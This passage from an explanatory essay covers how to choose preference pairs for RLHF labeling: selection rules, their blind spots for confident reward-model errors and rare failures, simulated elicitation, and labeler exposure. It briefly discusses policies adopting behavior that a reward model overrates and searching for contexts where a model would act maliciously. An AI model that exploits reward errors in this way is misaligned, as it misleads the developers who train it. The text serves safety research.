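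They tested the rule by using it to choose existing HH-RLHF pairs, 50 at a time, and fitting a simple reward model to fixed features from a small Gemma model. Over 50 runs, this reward model was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than reward models trained on pairs chosen by five other rules. When each model picked the best of eight responses, two other reward models scored its picks higher at all three label budgets tested, though some differences were within the margin of error.

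In a separate test on 100 artificial pairs, with budgets of 10,048 and 20,000 labels, a more elaborate version of Zhao and Jun's method settled more pairs than the same five alternatives. The simplest alternative, which always selects the pair closest to a tie, did much worse than the rest. The closest pairs all involved the same feature direction, so it used most of its labels on that direction and left many easy pairs unsettled. A developer who labels only close calls could similarly neglect an obvious failure.

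### Do these rules find bad behavior?

Rules that favor likely winners select fewer poor responses, because a response with a low estimated score rarely ranks first. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the average rejected response scored 4.58 under DTS, compared with 3.56 under random selection.

This does little harm if the reward model already scores poor responses correctly. If the model overrates a bad response, a rule that selects likely winners will pick that response for labeling. In the three-response example, the bad type's mistaken score of 3 makes it the likely winner whenever it appears among the candidates, and the label then exposes the mistake. But these rules lose contrasting comparisons, such as those between refusing and complying.

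Uncertainty rules have the opposite weakness, because they can miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence. Suppose the heads estimate an average lead of $\Delta$ for one response, with a standard deviation of $s$. If $s$ is small, the variance that Asghari and colleagues use is about

$$\big(\sigma(\Delta)\,[1-\sigma(\Delta)]\big)^2 s^2.$$

For a pair with a 5-point lead to have the same variance as a tied pair, the heads have to disagree about 38 times as much. Large mistaken leads do the most damage in training, and they are also the hardest to detect with this rule.

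After 5,000 pairs, the earlier reward model with one feature for sounding confident scored the bad response 2 points above the good one (give or take 0.18) and the good one 1 point above the mediocre one (give or take 0.09). Zhao and Jun's rule would count both comparisons as settled. If one had to be rechecked, the rule would select good against mediocre, which can't reveal the error. Asghari and colleagues' rule would slightly favor good against bad, but the heads' probabilities vary by only about one percentage point on either pair, so noise would probably determine the choice.

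If even one head in ten scored the bad response at −5, the standard deviation of the probabilities would rise to about 26 percentage points, and the rule would almost certainly select the pair. So a developer could use most labels on uncertain pairs and reserve some for the highest-scoring candidates, whether or not the heads agree on them.

A selection rule can only choose from responses the policy generates. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million responses and training doesn't make it more common. If the policy generates 16 candidates for each of 20,000 prompts, the failure will appear 0.32 times on average. If labelers see two of the 16 candidates, chosen at random, they will see the failure 0.04 times on average. A perfect rule would show them every occurrence, but that is only eight times as many.

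The shortage is worse if the failure depends on unusual prompts. Asghari and colleagues' system chooses responses but not prompts, though they list choosing prompts as a possible extension. If the policy refuses a dangerous request in all 16 responses, the selected pair will contain two refusals, as in the bomb-making example.

Variety among the candidates also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest of their 30 models, the average policy gain under DRTS fell from 11.2 to 1.7 points. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 9.0 points. Sixteen samples from one well-trained policy may also be too similar to each other.

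Even the low-scoring responses that DRTS found were not necessarily harmful. The labeling model scored responses on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, so an answer that obeyed a harmful instruction could score well. Better coverage of low-scoring responses helps safety only if the labels reflect harm.

### Bringing failures out before deployment

A developer who can't wait for a rare failure to appear can search for prompts that cause it. AISI calls a general version of this problem "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding out whether a model contains enough information to construct situations in which it would behave maliciously. A solution could supply training data that resembles deployment more closely. AISI lists the problem as open, so developers still depend on red-teaming and on searches like those in the previous section, which find only some of the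 failures.

Letting a model decline risky prompts can make bad behavior harder to find. AISI notes that declining reduces immediate risk but also removes the model's answers to those prompts from training. A developer could still sample and label such answers privately.

When an agent acts in the world, producing bad behavior to label it may be harmful. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by labeling simulated behavior. Its method, Sim-OPRL, first learns from recordings how an environment responds to actions. It then collects every reward function that fits the labels so far, finds the best policy for each, and simulates the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain. A labeler compares the simulated results.

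In a simulated sepsis treatment task, the method needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Choosing uncertain pairs from the recordings took about 642. A method that could try treatments directly in the task environment needed only 75, so learning from a simulation built from the recordings took about three times as many comparisons. That simulation is also unreliable where the recordings contain little data, and the method avoids those regions.

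Pace and colleagues designed the method to avoid using comparisons on behavior with low rewards. It still selects bad behavior that some plausible reward function ranks first, which is the bad behavior that training might adopt. In their theory, this targeted sampling removes the reward's concentrability coefficient from the bound. Like the earlier guarantees, the bound assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

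They also found that learning rewards generally took more comparisons as the recorded policy got worse, but that rewards were also hard to learn from recordings that were entirely optimal and lacked variety.

### Labeling harm during training or in advance

Online collection needs fewer labels, but training has to pause while people label each batch. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and if each round took an hour, labeling would add 13 days to training. Zhao and Jun chose batches of 50 because updating after every label is often impractical. When labels are collected in advance, many people can work in parallel, and developers can reuse the labels for later models.

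Active selection also reduces labeling but requires more computing. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, while the selection loop took 32. The extra computing is worthwhile when a doctor must do the labeling, but not when a cheap model can do it.

Labelers see different amounts of harmful material depending on whether labels are collected in advance or during training. Under the earlier plan to cover 200 known kinds of failure, people would read 6,000 bad responses, including many that the policy might never produce. If the policy gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, 20,000 online pairs contain only about four. But exposure during training can rise suddenly. In the three-response example, a batch of 64 pairs from the policy at $\beta = 0.2$ would contain about 108 bad responses. Developers who collect harmful responses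 in advance can also warn labelers and let them choose topics, whereas during training a disturbing response may reach someone who expected a harmless topic such as recipes. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both used models as labelers, so the savings they report don't account for time spent waiting for human labels or the effects on the people providing them.

A mix of responses from the current policy and a prepared set of failures covers more than either source alone. With an even split, the density ratio for any response is at most twice what it would be using only the source that covers that response better. The prepared set can include severe failures that someone can name, and the current policy's responses can reveal habits such as the counseling policy's "Okay", provided labelers see enough responses together to notice the repetition.

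Developers should keep old failures in the data after correcting them. Once the reward model scores a failure correctly, the policy stops producing it, so new online pairs no longer contain it. If later updates use only recent labels, the reward model could start making the old mistake again. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing training examples from all the pairs collected so far.

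The final policy can be pessimistic even if the data was collected optimistically. Huang and colleagues propose training the final policy with a pessimistic offline method on all the data collected online, and they prove that the policy's loss eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ without the coverability term. Sim-OPRL also uses optimism about rewards to choose comparisons and pessimism to choose the final policy. Some pessimism is still useful with fresh labels because labelers make mistakes. Ye and colleagues keep a KL penalty in online training partly because labelers may be unrepresentative or short of time.
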